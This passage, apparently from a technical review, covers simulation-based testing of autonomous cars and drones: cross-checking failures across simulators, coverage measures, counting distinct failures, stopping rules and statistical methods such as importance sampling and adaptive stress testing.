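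It is less clear how much MultiSim improves on searching in one simulator. On average, 70% of its sampled failures were valid. For single-simulator searches, the paper gives 47% in its introduction but appears to give 65% in its summary of results. The comparison also favours MultiSim, because its failures had to recur in all five repeats in one simulator, while failures from a single-simulator search had to recur in all five repeats in each of two simulators. If a car fails 90% of the time in every simulator, it has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row and a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

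For DAVE-2, searching in one simulator and checking the failures in another afterwards found about as many valid failures as MultiSim. MultiSim helped more with TCP, where its best simulator pairs found significantly more valid failures than some of the single-simulator searches. A team with a second simulator might start by using it only to check failures, and add it to the search if most of them turn out to be invalid.

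### Choosing a simulator for each test

Running every test in two detailed simulators takes a lot of computing time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs a detailed simulator with a faster, simpler one and chooses between them for each test. The fast simulators ran tests 1.8 to 4 times as quickly as the detailed ones, partly because they give the driving software the true positions of obstacles instead of simulated sensor data.

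SimFusion first runs a set of tests in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, and records which tests they agree on as pass or fail. It then trains a classifier on these results to predict agreement from the numbers that define a test. During the search, a test goes to the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 80%, and to the detailed one otherwise. NSGA-II uses the scores from both simulators. After the search, the researchers rerun failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one.

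SimFusion was tested on Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, in scenarios with a crossing pedestrian and with a car cutting in. It was also tested on FrenetiX, a motion planner, in a motorway lane change. The table gives the number of failures confirmed in the detailed simulator, averaged over six searches. In each column, all methods had the same search time.

| Search | Crossing pedestrian | Car cutting in | Motorway lane change |
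|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 16.7 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76.2 | 128.7 | 16.2 |
| Detailed simulator with a surrogate model | 164.0 | 87.7 | 36.5 |
| SimFusion | 246.8 | 177.3 | 43.8 |

SimFusion has the highest average in every column, but its lead on the motorway is weak. The paper reports a statistically significant difference and a large effect for the motorway, which the published counts do not support. SimFusion beats the surrogate method in only 20 of the 36 possible pairs of searches, counting ties as half. That gives an effect size of 0.56, which is close to no difference.

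The researchers also compared SimFusion with choosing the simulator at random. SimFusion found 17% more failures with Autoware Mini and 22% more with FrenetiX, so the classifier helps. But if SimFusion's 43.8 motorway failures are 22% more, random choice found about 36, which is more than twice as many as the detailed simulator found alone. Most of SimFusion's motorway gain over the detailed simulator therefore seems to come from mixing the simulators, although the researchers attribute it to the classifier.

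The agreement rate also needs caution because nearly all the agreement was on tests that passed. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of tests for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but they agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all tests. The paper states that the fast simulator misses failures more often than it reports false ones, but the precision and recall figures in one of its footnotes imply the opposite, so at least one of the two must be wrong. A tester would want to know which, because a false failure only requires a rerun, while a missed failure stays hidden.

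The fast simulator missed many failures. When the researchers reran a sample of its passing tests in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% on the motorway. In the search that used only the detailed simulator, 21% of all pedestrian tests failed. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but a pass in the fast simulator was weak evidence of safety. SimFusion is better suited to finding failures quickly than to estimating how often the system fails.

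The classifier also needs training data, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini. When divided among six searches, this time raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the surrogate method's 99 seconds. The increase would be larger for a single search.

### Does it happen outside simulation?

Both MultiSim and SimFusion rely on a simulator for the final check of whether a failure is valid. The systems in the SimFusion study also drive real vehicles, a Lexus at the University of Tartu and a Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich, but the researchers did not try to reproduce the simulated failures on them. A failure that passes every check described so far may still not occur on a real road.

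*SensoDat* (2024) reports that drone tests behaved differently in the real world and in simulation, and also between repeated simulations. Wagner and colleagues, cited by Sorokin and colleagues, translated real drives into simulated ones and found that the errors came mainly from the modelled sensors. A tester who finds a perception failure should therefore check the simulated camera or radar especially carefully.

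Starting from a logged flight, as SURREALIST does, narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but confirming a failure requires physical runs like those Mullins's team carried out in the water. Engineers can work up to these runs by first connecting the real onboard computer to the simulation, which Zhong and colleagues call hardware-in-the-loop testing, to see whether the failure depends on the timing of an ordinary PC. They can then stage the scenario on a closed track, with a soft dummy in place of a pedestrian, or fly the drone with a virtual obstacle in its path. The strongest confirmation is a physical failure that develops the same way as the simulated one, for example because the system detects the same object too late.

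If the failure does not occur in physical tests, the result is harder to interpret. Even if five physical runs all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 45%. Engineers should also compare the measured paths, speeds and detections with those in the simulation. If the real pedestrian was half a second later than the simulated one, the runs did not reproduce the simulated test.

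It also helps to physically run some tests that passed in simulation, because running only the failing tests can reveal false alarms but not dangers that the simulator missed.

### Why a search is drawn to errors

A genetic algorithm moves towards any simulator error that raises the score, whereas random testing finds simulator errors only by chance.

Suppose a real weakness affects 1% of possible tests and a simulator error affects another 1%. A thousand random tests will trigger each about ten times. If the error lets a car drive through a barrier and hit something at full speed, tests that trigger it may score higher than tests that expose the real weakness. The genetic algorithm will then focus most of its later tests on the error, and nearly all the failures it reports may be invalid.

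Some of DAVE-2's failures in BeamNG may come from the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane in BeamNG when a road segment shorter than 15 metres came before a left turn, but it stayed in its lane in other simulators. Their generator draws segment lengths between 10 and 20 metres, so it can easily produce such segments, and a search that uses only BeamNG would probably produce more of them. A search can also find failures caused by errors outside the simulator. The Dawn search, for example, led engineers to faults in the scripts that scored its tests.

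Random variation has a similar effect. A harmless test that fails by chance in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, and a 99% chance in a hundred. When a population is full of near-copies of one test, the search effectively repeats that test many times, even if it runs each copy only once.

Amini and colleagues demonstrated the effect of keeping the worst result from a noisy simulator by running random testing in two ways. One version ran each test once, and the other ran each test several times and kept the most dangerous score. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. It also ran more simulations, so it had more chances to find real failures as well as accidental ones. The experiment did not include a genetic algorithm, but many searches also keep the worst result.

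Testers can limit the problem by averaging several runs, as Zou and colleagues did, and by rerunning the best tests with new random seeds before breeding from them. Checking some failures from random testing in the same way would also be useful. If 10% of those are invalid but 60% of the search's failures are, the search is probably exploiting an error.

### What strict filters discard

Strict checks can discard tests that expose real dangers. Many realism filters compare a test with recorded traffic and reject it if it looks too unusual, but serious accidents often involve unusual events. If a fleet has a million encounters a day, an event that occurs once in 100,000 encounters happens about ten times a day. A filter that rejects everything rarer than one in 10,000 would discard any test of that event.

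Requiring simulators to agree can have the same effect. Sorokin and colleagues observed that their classifier mostly predicted disagreement for roads between the clear passes and the clear failures. Mullins and colleagues considered roads near that boundary the most informative. Sorokin and colleagues also noticed that the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other simulators, so a failure that appears only in Udacity could be a real hazard for a car with limited steering.

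MultiSim's requirement of five failures in five runs is also strict, rejecting 41% of tests on which the car leaves its lane nine times out of ten. This is reasonable for a study that needs failures beyond doubt, but a developer would want to know about all of these tests.

Deleting a test is justified only if it breaches physical limits and those limits are correct. Tests that are merely rare, flaky or specific to one simulator can go into a separate list with the reason attached. Engineers can then examine a random sample of that list to estimate how many real hazards the filters set aside. If 10 of 200 sampled tests are real hazards, a list of 10,000 probably contains about 500.

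## Measuring how much of the test space was covered

By checking its failures, a team learns whether the problems it found are real, but not where it has yet to look. To find out, engineers measure coverage. They list the things a test could exercise, such as junction types or speed ranges, and compute

coverage = (items that at least one test exercised) / (all items on the list).

A computer program has a fixed number of lines, so a tester can list them all. The situations a vehicle meets in driving or flying can't be listed this way, because speeds and distances vary continuously and the situation changes from one moment to the next. There are infinitely many speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, so the tester has to group them and let one test stand for the whole group. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, call the assumption behind this a uniformity hypothesis.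 The hypothesis holds if the system behaves the same way throughout a group, or at least fails in the same way.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard way of grouping. Araujo and colleagues found that many of the studies they reviewed had no rigorous measure of whether testing was adequate or effective. Most of the others used generic measures, such as the number of failures.

### Code and requirements

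Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that ran during the tests. For the most critical software, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires a stricter form, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if an object is near and getting closer", this takes three tests, one where both conditions hold and one where each condition holds alone.

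Code coverage cannot reveal missing code. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, give the example of overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. If nobody wrote code for that situation, a test suite can execute every line without testing it. Code coverage is even less informative for learned systems. Many neural networks perform the same calculations on every image, so a single image can execute nearly all of the code. Software that looks up its actions in a table, as ACAS Xu does, may also run the same few lines in every encounter while using different parts of the table.

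Requirements coverage, the share of written requirements that the tests have checked, has a similar gap because it leaves out any requirement that nobody wrote down. Still, 12 of the 26 publications reviewed in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) used it, while 8 used scenario coverage and 6 used situation coverage.

### Cells of a grid and pairs of values

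Nine numbers define a drone encounter. If each can take ten values, there are 10⁹ possible combinations, and even a million tests cover at most 0.1% of them. The fraction of combinations covered doesn't help compare test suites, because it is close to zero for every suite that is practical to run.

Combinatorial testing counts combinations of only a few parameters at a time. Wotawa (2022) explains in *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* that this works if failures come from interactions between relatively few parameters. In the most common version, pairwise testing, every pair of values from two different parameters must occur together in at least one test.

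Nine parameters form 36 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations of values, which makes 3,600 in total. Each test covers 36 of these combinations, so the tester needs at least 3,600/36 = 100 tests. In practice the number is somewhat higher because some overlap between tests is unavoidable.

Random tests need longer. A random test contains a given pair of values with probability 1/100, so the chance that n tests cover that pair is

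1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance that a given pair has been covered reaches 99% at about 460 random tests, but about 35 of the 3,600 pairs will still be missing then. The tester needs about 1,270 random tests for a 99% chance of covering every pair.

| Random tests | Average share of pairs covered | Average number of pairs missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1,318 |
| 200 | 87% | 482 |
| 460 | 99% | 35 |
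| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.2 |

Wotawa describes a pairwise suite for an automated emergency braking system with 39 parameters. The suite's 993 tests covered all 71,337 permissible pairs of values, and 17 of the tests ended in a crash. One scenario ended safely on a dry road but in a crash on a wet one. Covering every combination of three values would have taken 34,634 tests. At two minutes per simulation, those tests would take 48 days to run, compared with 33 hours for the pairwise suite.

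Pairwise testing does not reliably catch failures that need more than two particular values. In the earlier example, a drone crashes only if five conditions hold at once, each with a probability of 1 in 10. A suite of 100 pairwise tests has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering that crash.

The score also depends on how finely the tester divides each parameter's range. With 20 values per parameter instead of 10, the share of pairs covered by the same 1,000 random tests drops from nearly all to about 92%. The coarser grid scores higher only because each test represents a wider interval. If a drone fails only within a quarter of one interval, a random test in that interval has a 3 in 4 chance of missing the failure, but the interval still counts as covered.

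### Why a converged search covers less

A genetic algorithm usually covers fewer pairs than the same number of random tests. Suppose it runs 200 encounters in each of five generations, as Zou and colleagues did with their nine parameters. The first generation is random and covers about 87% of the pairs. If the population then narrows to three of the ten values for each parameter, the remaining 800 tests can contain only 36 × 3 × 3 = 324 different pairs. The first generation has already covered most of these, so the later tests add only about 43 new pairs. The search covers about 88% of the pairs in total, while 1,000 random tests would cover practically all of them.

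Real populations narrow more gradually than in this example, and mutation keeps introducing other values, so the gap would usually be smaller. The search is also meant to concentrate on a small region. But the number of tests is not a reliable measure of how much a search explored, since nearly all the coverage here came from the first fifth of the tests. A tester who wants both broad coverage and a focused search can run a pairwise suite first and use its most dangerous tests as the genetic algorithm's starting population.

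### Situations, maps and operating conditions

Situation coverage is the share of a system's possible situations that the tests have included. Alexander and colleagues proposed it for autonomous robots and illustrated it with a self-driving car at junctions. If roads can leave a junction only to the north, south, east and west, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible junction shapes, including dead ends. The self-driving car can meet four types of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians.

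A tester could require every shape and every type to appear in the tests, which gives 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover. Requiring every type at every shape gives 15 × 4 = 60 cases. But tests can cover all 60 and still miss a serious fault. For example, the car might turn at the same time as a long lorry without allowing for the way the lorry's rear swings out. This is dangerous only if the two approach from particular directions at particular times, and the cases specify neither. Alexander and colleagues therefore suggest that a tester might want about ten different tests for each case.

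Measured coverage also depends on when the tester counts a situation as covered. If a map contains a lorry and a T-junction, a program can count "lorry at a T-junction" as covered before the simulation starts, although the car may never meet the lorry there. Counting it only after the car meets the lorry there is more convincing, but makes it harder to generate tests for specific situations not yet covered.

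Figures for situation coverage may not be comparable, because researchers define "situation" in different ways. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) cites two definitions: the configuration before the simulation starts, and the conditions that determine behaviour at a particular moment. A run contains one situation under the first definition but may contain hundreds under the second. Researchers also need to rebuild the list of situations for each application. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies situation coverage to a drone in a mine, and *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander) applies it to robots that work beside people.

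Map coverage, the share of road segments or junctions that the vehicle has driven through, is easier to compute because a program can read it from the recorded positions. It can help testers find places where the map is wrong, like those where Apollo stopped permanently in the scenoRITA tests. But one drive along an empty street counts as much as ten drives in heavy traffic, and full coverage of one town shows little about a town with different junctions.

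To measure coverage of the operational design domain, the tester lists the permitted road types, weather, speeds and other conditions, and counts how many the tests have included. Regulators have begun to require such figures. According to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, a United Nations regulation requires developers to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their coverage of the domain. The quoted passages also mention the domain's boundaries, but they specify "reasonable" coverage without setting a percentage.

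A coverage measure should take each feature's limits from the domain, not from the tests. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) describes a measure that instead uses the lowest and highest values in the test suite, and acknowledges that the gaps it reveals are only relative to that suite. If a suite covers every speed from 30 to 50 km/h, its coverage by this measure is 100%, even if the car is meant to drive at 100 km/h. Adding one test at 70 km/h doubles the range and cuts the coverage to about half, although the suite has improved.

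### What the system did

All the measures of conditions can count tests in which the system did nothing. Wotawa reports that more than 60 of 106 random tests of an emergency braking system never brought the car close enough to anything to activate the system. Each of these tests still adds 36 pairs to the total if it has nine parameters.

One way to avoid this is to count the states the system passes through. *CPS Engineering* (2021) points out that physical behaviour has no equivalent of lines of code to count. It suggests dividing the states a system can reach into cells and recording which cells the test trajectories visit. For a car following another, a state might consist of the gap and both speeds. A run that starts in one cell may pass through dozens of others. The difficulty is working out which cells are reachable, because only those should count towards the total.

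*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines what the vehicle senses with where it could go. The program calculates the region the vehicle could physically reach from its current state, discards anything the sensors detect outside it, and describes what remains with a simple geometric approximation. Tests that produce the same approximations count as similar, and a test that produces new ones increases the coverage. If the program looks three seconds ahead, a wall 60 metres away is irrelevant to a car moving at 5 metres per second but not to one moving at 25, so the same street can count as two different environments.

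Geometry alone cannot distinguish a child from a post of the same size in the same place. In *S3C*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues instead describe a scene by the relations between its objects, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. This captures more of the scene's meaning, but two scenes with identical relations may differ in the distances that determine whether the car can stop.

Testers can also count the system's actions, such as braking, changing lanes or giving way. If the car never gives way, the tests may never have required it or a fault may have prevented it, so the tester has to check whether any test contained a situation that called for it. Similarly, the monitors around AutoResolver, NASA's conflict-resolution software, showed that none of 3.5 million tests had exercised one of its rules.

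### Counting distinct failures

Testers also want to know how many different problems the failing tests represent. They often measure the distance between failing tests and treat those closer than a threshold as duplicates. They first need to put the parameters on a common scale, or a difference of 10 metres will count for more than a difference of 5 metres per second just because 10 is the larger number.

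Suppose six collisions differ only in the other car's speed, which was 10, 11, 12, 20, 21 or 30 metres per second. One rule joins any two failures that differ by no more than the threshold, and counts the resulting chains. The number of distinct failures then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold (m/s) | Distinct failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 |

Another rule goes through the failures in order and discards any that lies within the threshold of one it has already kept. With a threshold of 1, it keeps four failures (10, 12, 20 and 30) if it starts from the lowest speed. If it starts from 11, it discards 10 and 12 and keeps only three, so the count also depends on the order of the tests.

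Distances between tests also grow with the number of parameters. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, two random tests are typically about 0.4 apart with one parameter and 1.2 apart with nine. A threshold that removes many duplicates when tests have few parameters may therefore remove almost none when they have many. Clustering programs have the same problem, because they need a threshold or another setting that affects the number of groups. The popular k-means method requires the tester to choose the number of groups in advance, so it cannot count failures.

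In Zhong and colleagues' survey of 32 generators, researchers who wanted varied failures judged variety in different ways. AsFault and AutoFuzz used distances between inputs, another generator used regions of the input space, and AV-Fuzzer relied on human judgement. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) reports a contest that assessed how well tools exposed failures and how diverse those failures were.

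A developer mostly needs to know how many faults to fix, and the distances between failing tests are a weak guide to that number. One fault in pedestrian detection can cause collisions all over a map, while two nearly identical tests can fail for different reasons. A more direct method is to fix one fault, rerun all the failing tests several times, and group those that now pass. This is slow, and a single fix can hide a second fault by changing the car's route. For comparing generators, it is more practical to report the number of distinct failures at several distance thresholds. If one generator leads at all of them, its lead doesn't depend on which of those thresholds is chosen.

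### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Some studies report a clear link between coverage and failures. Hildebrandt and colleagues studied two driving systems in two simulators and found a high positive correlation between PhysCov and the number of crashes. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) reports a strong correlation between the number of bugs found in simulation and its measures of a test suite's diversity and coverage.

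A correlation like this can arise because some suites are larger than others. Suppose every test has a 5% chance of failing, wherever it lies on the grid. A suite of 500 tests will cover more of the grid than a suite of 50 and contain about ten times as many failures, even though coverage has no effect on the failure rate. A useful comparison therefore needs suites of equal size or running time.

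Hawkins and Alexander made such a comparison with a simple simulated car that had to find its way to a target. They described each map by three distances, such as the distance from the start to the target, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6³ = 216 cells. One program generated random maps but simulated only those that filled an empty cell. The other had the same computing time and simulated every random map it generated. Hawkins and Alexander planted seven faults in the car's software and ran each map once with each fault. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

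| Measure | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Maps simulated | about 170 | 218 |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | about 27% | about 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

The guided program covered more than twice as many cells as the random one but found no additional faults. It found slightly more faults per map, probably because many of its maps had longer routes with more chances to overtake, but those routes also took longer to simulate. Multiplying the number of maps by the faults per map gives about 860 detections for the guided program and 980 for the random one in the same time.

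The experiment was a weak test of coverage because the researchers chose faults that were easy to trigger. The car's software was also immature, and about a third of runs included an accident even without a planted fault. If a harmless planted fault was active in a run that had an accident for another reason, the program counted the fault as found. After 20 runs with a harmless fault active, the chance that this had happened at least once would be 99.97%.

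Hawkins and Alexander also compared suites with between 38% and 68% coverage and found only a weak relationship between coverage and faults (r² = 0.17). But they measured the share of runs that revealed a fault, not the number of different faults each suite found. Adding many unusual tests, most of which reveal no fault, can raise both a suite's coverage and the number of different faults it finds while lowering the share of runs that reveal one.

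*Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) used the more detailed CARLA simulator to test a car that met one other vehicle at a T-junction. The tests drew on 12 combinations of routes and eight weather or road conditions with six levels each. A guided program favoured the routes and levels it had used least. The researchers planted three faults one at a time, ran 100 tests for each, and subtracted the 30 failures that occurred without any planted fault. The guided program triggered the faults 28, 21 and 7 times, compared with 39, 24 and 10 times for random testing.

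Those differences are small enough to be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander argue that the real benefit was a more even spread of tests, which made the failure rate for each combination of routes more reliable. That is plausible, but 100 tests over 12 route combinations is only about eight each. If four of eight tests fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 16% to 84%. The program also balanced each condition separately, so it covered very few of the roughly 20 million combinations of all the conditions.

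Proma and Alexander, in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, also found that situation coverage had no advantage over random generation at a junction. These negative results are somewhat more credible because Alexander had helped to propose situation coverage and expected it to work. Coverage may still help with a mature system, which rarely fails and may do so only in situations that random tests seldom reach. Hawkins and Alexander expect guided testing to be more useful there, but they could not test this in their experiment.

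The evidence supports using coverage to find gaps in a test suite more than using it to grade the suite. If no test contains a cyclist at a roundabout, the team knows what to test next. But a suite with 80% coverage may be no better at finding faults than one with 40%, especially if the parameters used to measure coverage have little to do with the faults.

### Factors that nobody put in the model

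A coverage measure based on a list cannot reveal what is missing from the list. Alexander and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that leaves an icy road to avoid a crash and steers onto a surface it identifies as grass. The grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a group of children. If the testers' list of surfaces includes tarmac, ice and grass but not snow, the robot can pass tests on every listed surface and coverage will be 100%.

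Real crashes can also involve several factors that a model might omit. Wotawa lists four for a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit a truck: a bridge before the truck, a curved lane, the truck's white colour and a driver who did not react. A test model with road curves and vehicle types but only one colour of truck could reach full pairwise coverage without including this situation. Even if the model contained all four factors, pairwise testing would not guarantee a test that combined them.

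The number of objects in a test is a similar choice. *Testing the Safe Behavior of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schmidt, 2023) used experiments to work out how many obstacles drone tests should include, and found it was five or eight, depending on the kind of defect the tests were meant to expose. A model limited to five obstacles might therefore be adequate for one kind of defect but leave out relevant tests for another.

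A team can estimate how much its model omits by checking it against events the team did not use to build it. If the model cannot represent something in 6 of 50 accident reports, it probably omits a substantial part of what matters. Alexander and colleagues expect that defining situations separately from the system's design makes testers less likely to repeat the developers' mistaken assumptions. With little effort, testers can also vary settings that nobody has listed as parameters, such as paint colours and the position of the sun, instead of leaving them at the simulator's defaults.

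### When to stop testing

Teams most often stop testing because they run out of time or money. They can make better use of the budget by combining this limit with one or more of the following rules.

A team can stop testing when it reaches a coverage target, such as testing every pair of values once and every important situation ten times. It must first remove impossible combinations, such as a pedestrian moving at 50 kilometres an hour, or it can never reach 100%. The main weakness is that a program can meet the target with easy tests. Alexander and colleagues therefore warn against generating tests from a coverage measure alone, and recommend using several measures together.

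**Testing can stop when new types of failure stop appearing.** If 300 random tests in a row reveal no new type, we can be 95% confident that the chance of the next test revealing one is at most about 1%. This calculation does not apply to a genetic algorithm, because its tests depend on earlier ones. AV-Fuzzer, for example, went 180 hours without finding a new type of collision, probably because of the limits of its search.

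**Testing can stop when different searches find the same failures.** Schmidt compared three search algorithms on a drone and found that even the best missed several challenging situations. If one search finds 10 types of failure, another finds 8, and 4 of those types were found by both, a rough estimate of the total is 10 × 8/4 = 20. The two searches have found 14 types between them, so about six remain. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all types are equally easy to find. It will be too low if both searches favour the same obvious failures.

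**Testing can stop when the tests have found all the planted faults.** This rule checks the whole process, including the test oracle. But planted faults are often easier to find than real ones, and random testing found all seven planted faults in Hawkins and Alexander's experiment.

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu et al., 2023) uses a Gaussian process to model probabilities across the space of tests, then divides the space into regions above and below a chosen threshold. A team could stop testing once the model classifies nearly every region with high confidence. However, the model could still confidently misclassify a small dangerous region that lies between tests.

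The team should choose its coverage rules before testing starts, because afterwards it can nearly always find a grid or threshold that makes the completed tests look sufficient.

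## Using generated tests as safety evidence

Engineers usually present test results as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. How much a result matters depends on the claim. For example, one valid failure disproves the claim that a drone never collides with an aircraft approaching slowly from behind, however long the search took to find it. The same failure does not disprove the claim that fewer than one encounter in a million ends in a collision, because it doesn't show how often such encounters occur.

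A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues write that their genetic algorithm can find faults but cannot confirm their absence, yet they also suggest that developers can be more confident after searching long enough without finding a problem. Both statements can be true. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its software has a certain kind of fault, and that a search detects such a fault 90% of the time. After one clean search, the chance that the fault exists falls to

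(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%.

The 90% usually has to be estimated from planted faults or faults in earlier versions, so it may be too optimistic. The 9% is the chance that a fault exists, not the chance that the system fails on a given trip.

To rule out a failure, engineers need formal methods, which prove that a property holds in every case a mathematical model allows. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. A verification tool can check that such a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are level and the other aircraft is below. The proof does not cover whether a real pilot follows the advice in time.

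### Failure rates from random tests

A claim about how often a system fails needs tests that occur in the same proportions as in real operation. If n independent tests of this kind all pass, the 95% upper limit used earlier for repeats of a single test applies to the failure rate in operation:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 passes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million trips at the same confidence level, a team needs about three million passes in a row.

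When some tests fail, the estimated failure rate is the share of tests that failed. Its typical relative error is about 1/√k for k failures, so with 100 failures, the estimate is typically within about 10% of the true rate. Katz and colleagues note that if the probability of a near mid-air collision is one in a billion, testers must simulate billions of encounters for a reliable estimate.

The tests also have to be independent. If a program generates 10,000 tests by slightly altering 50 recorded trips, and the outcome depends mostly on the original trip, the team has closer to 50 independent tests, which raises the bound from 0.03% to about 6%.

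The choice of distribution can matter more than the number of tests. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results for ACAS X and for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners already carried. The table shows near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters in three simulated sets.

| Set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
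| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

The rate for the same version of ACAS X varies more than a hundredfold between the sets. Sampling error is already small in every set, so running more simulations would not show which rate applies to real airspace. But ACAS X did better than TCAS in all three sets, so the comparison between the systems is more robust than either system's rate.

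Aviation uses this in the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If an encounter model makes every kind of encounter twice as dangerous as it really is, the error cancels, but not if the model contains too many encounters of a kind that the system handles unusually well.

### Correcting for a dangerous set of tests

Random tests spend most of their time on situations where nothing happens. Importance sampling instead tests dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation, then corrects for this in the calculation. If test x has probability p(x) in operation and q(x) in the test set, the estimated failure rate is

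P_fail ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x_i)/q(x_i), summed over the tests that failed.

Suppose a vehicle meets a certain situation once in 10,000 trips and fails 85% of the time when it does. The situation then adds

0.0001 × 0.85 = 0.000085

to the failure rate, or 8.5 failures in 100,000 trips. This is true whether it made up 1% of the tests or 90%.

Importance sampling gives the same answer. Suppose a program picks this situation for 1,000 of 2,000 tests and an ordinary trip for the rest. Each test of the situation gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 850 of those 1,000 tests fail and no ordinary trips do, the estimated failure rate is 850 × 0.0002/2,000 = 0.000085. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.425.

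But the 1,000 ordinary trips show only that the failure rate on such trips is probably below 0.3%, and that limit is 35 times the dangerous situation's contribution to the risk. The team therefore still knows little about the total risk, even though it knows fairly precisely how much this one hazard adds.

An ordinary genetic algorithm gives no usable value for q(x), the probability of generating test x. A test in the fifth generation, for example, comes from parents that depended on earlier scores, so calculating its probability would require summing over every way the search could have gone. The share of similar tests in the final population cannot be used instead, because another run might converge on a different hazard. The search may also leave whole regions untested, and weighting the results cannot account for failures there.

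For a similar reason, the 85% may overstate the average failure rate for this situation. A search returns the worst examples it can find, and milder versions may fail much less often. To estimate the average, the team has to define the situation, for example by ranges of closing speed and climb rate, then sample within those ranges in the proportions expected in operation.

A team can still use the failures a genetic algorithm found to design an importance sample. It could fit a simple distribution r(x) around those failures, then draw half of a new set of tests from r and half from the operating distribution p. The sampling density is then q(x) = ½p(x) + ½r(x), which the program can calculate, and no importance weight p(x)/q(x) can exceed 2.

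That limit is valuable because large weights make the estimate unreliable, even though it is correct on average. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 trips, but a badly chosen test distribution includes it only once in 100,000 tests. With 1,000 tests, there is a 99% chance of missing it. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single failure with a weight of 100 usually produces an estimate of 10%, which is 100 times too high.

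Katz and colleagues agree that choosing the distribution is difficult, and point to the cross-entropy method, which improves the distribution over several rounds. In each round, the program draws tests, picks the most dangerous ones and fits the next distribution to them. This resembles a genetic algorithm, but the program always has a formula for the distribution it samples from, so it can calculate the weights.

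Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If one test in ten brings a car within 20 metres of another, one in ten of those brings it within 10 metres, and so on through six steps to a collision, the collision rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating this rate with 1,000 tests per step takes about 6,000 simulations. The program produces the tests for each new step by slightly altering those that reached the previous threshold, much like mutation in a genetic algorithm. Unlike a genetic algorithm, it accepts or rejects the changes by a rule that keeps the tests in the same proportions as in operation.

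### Searching for the likeliest failure

The most dangerous test is often too unlikely to matter much. Lee and colleagues point out that another car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment and cause an unavoidable collision. Their method, adaptive stress testing, therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure.

They applied it to encounters between aircraft that all carried a prototype of ACAS X. An encounter lasts up to 50 one-second steps, and the search influences how the pilots accelerate, turn, climb and descend at each step when they are not following the system's advice. The total reward for a path is

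G = Σ log p(x_t) + R if there is a near mid-air collision,

G = Σ log p(x_t) − d if the aircraft miss each other by a distance d.

Here p(x_t) is the probability density of the pilots' actions at step t under a statistical encounter model, and R is a bonus. The logarithms sum to the log density of the whole path, so among paths that end in a near mid-air collision, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The −d term guides the search before it has found such a path, as a graded fitness function would.

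The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, a form of reinforcement learning that builds a tree of possible sequences and spends more time on promising branches. It controls the simulation only by choosing random number seeds, which was useful because the FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see. Unlike Zou and colleagues, the researchers were testing the developers' own software.

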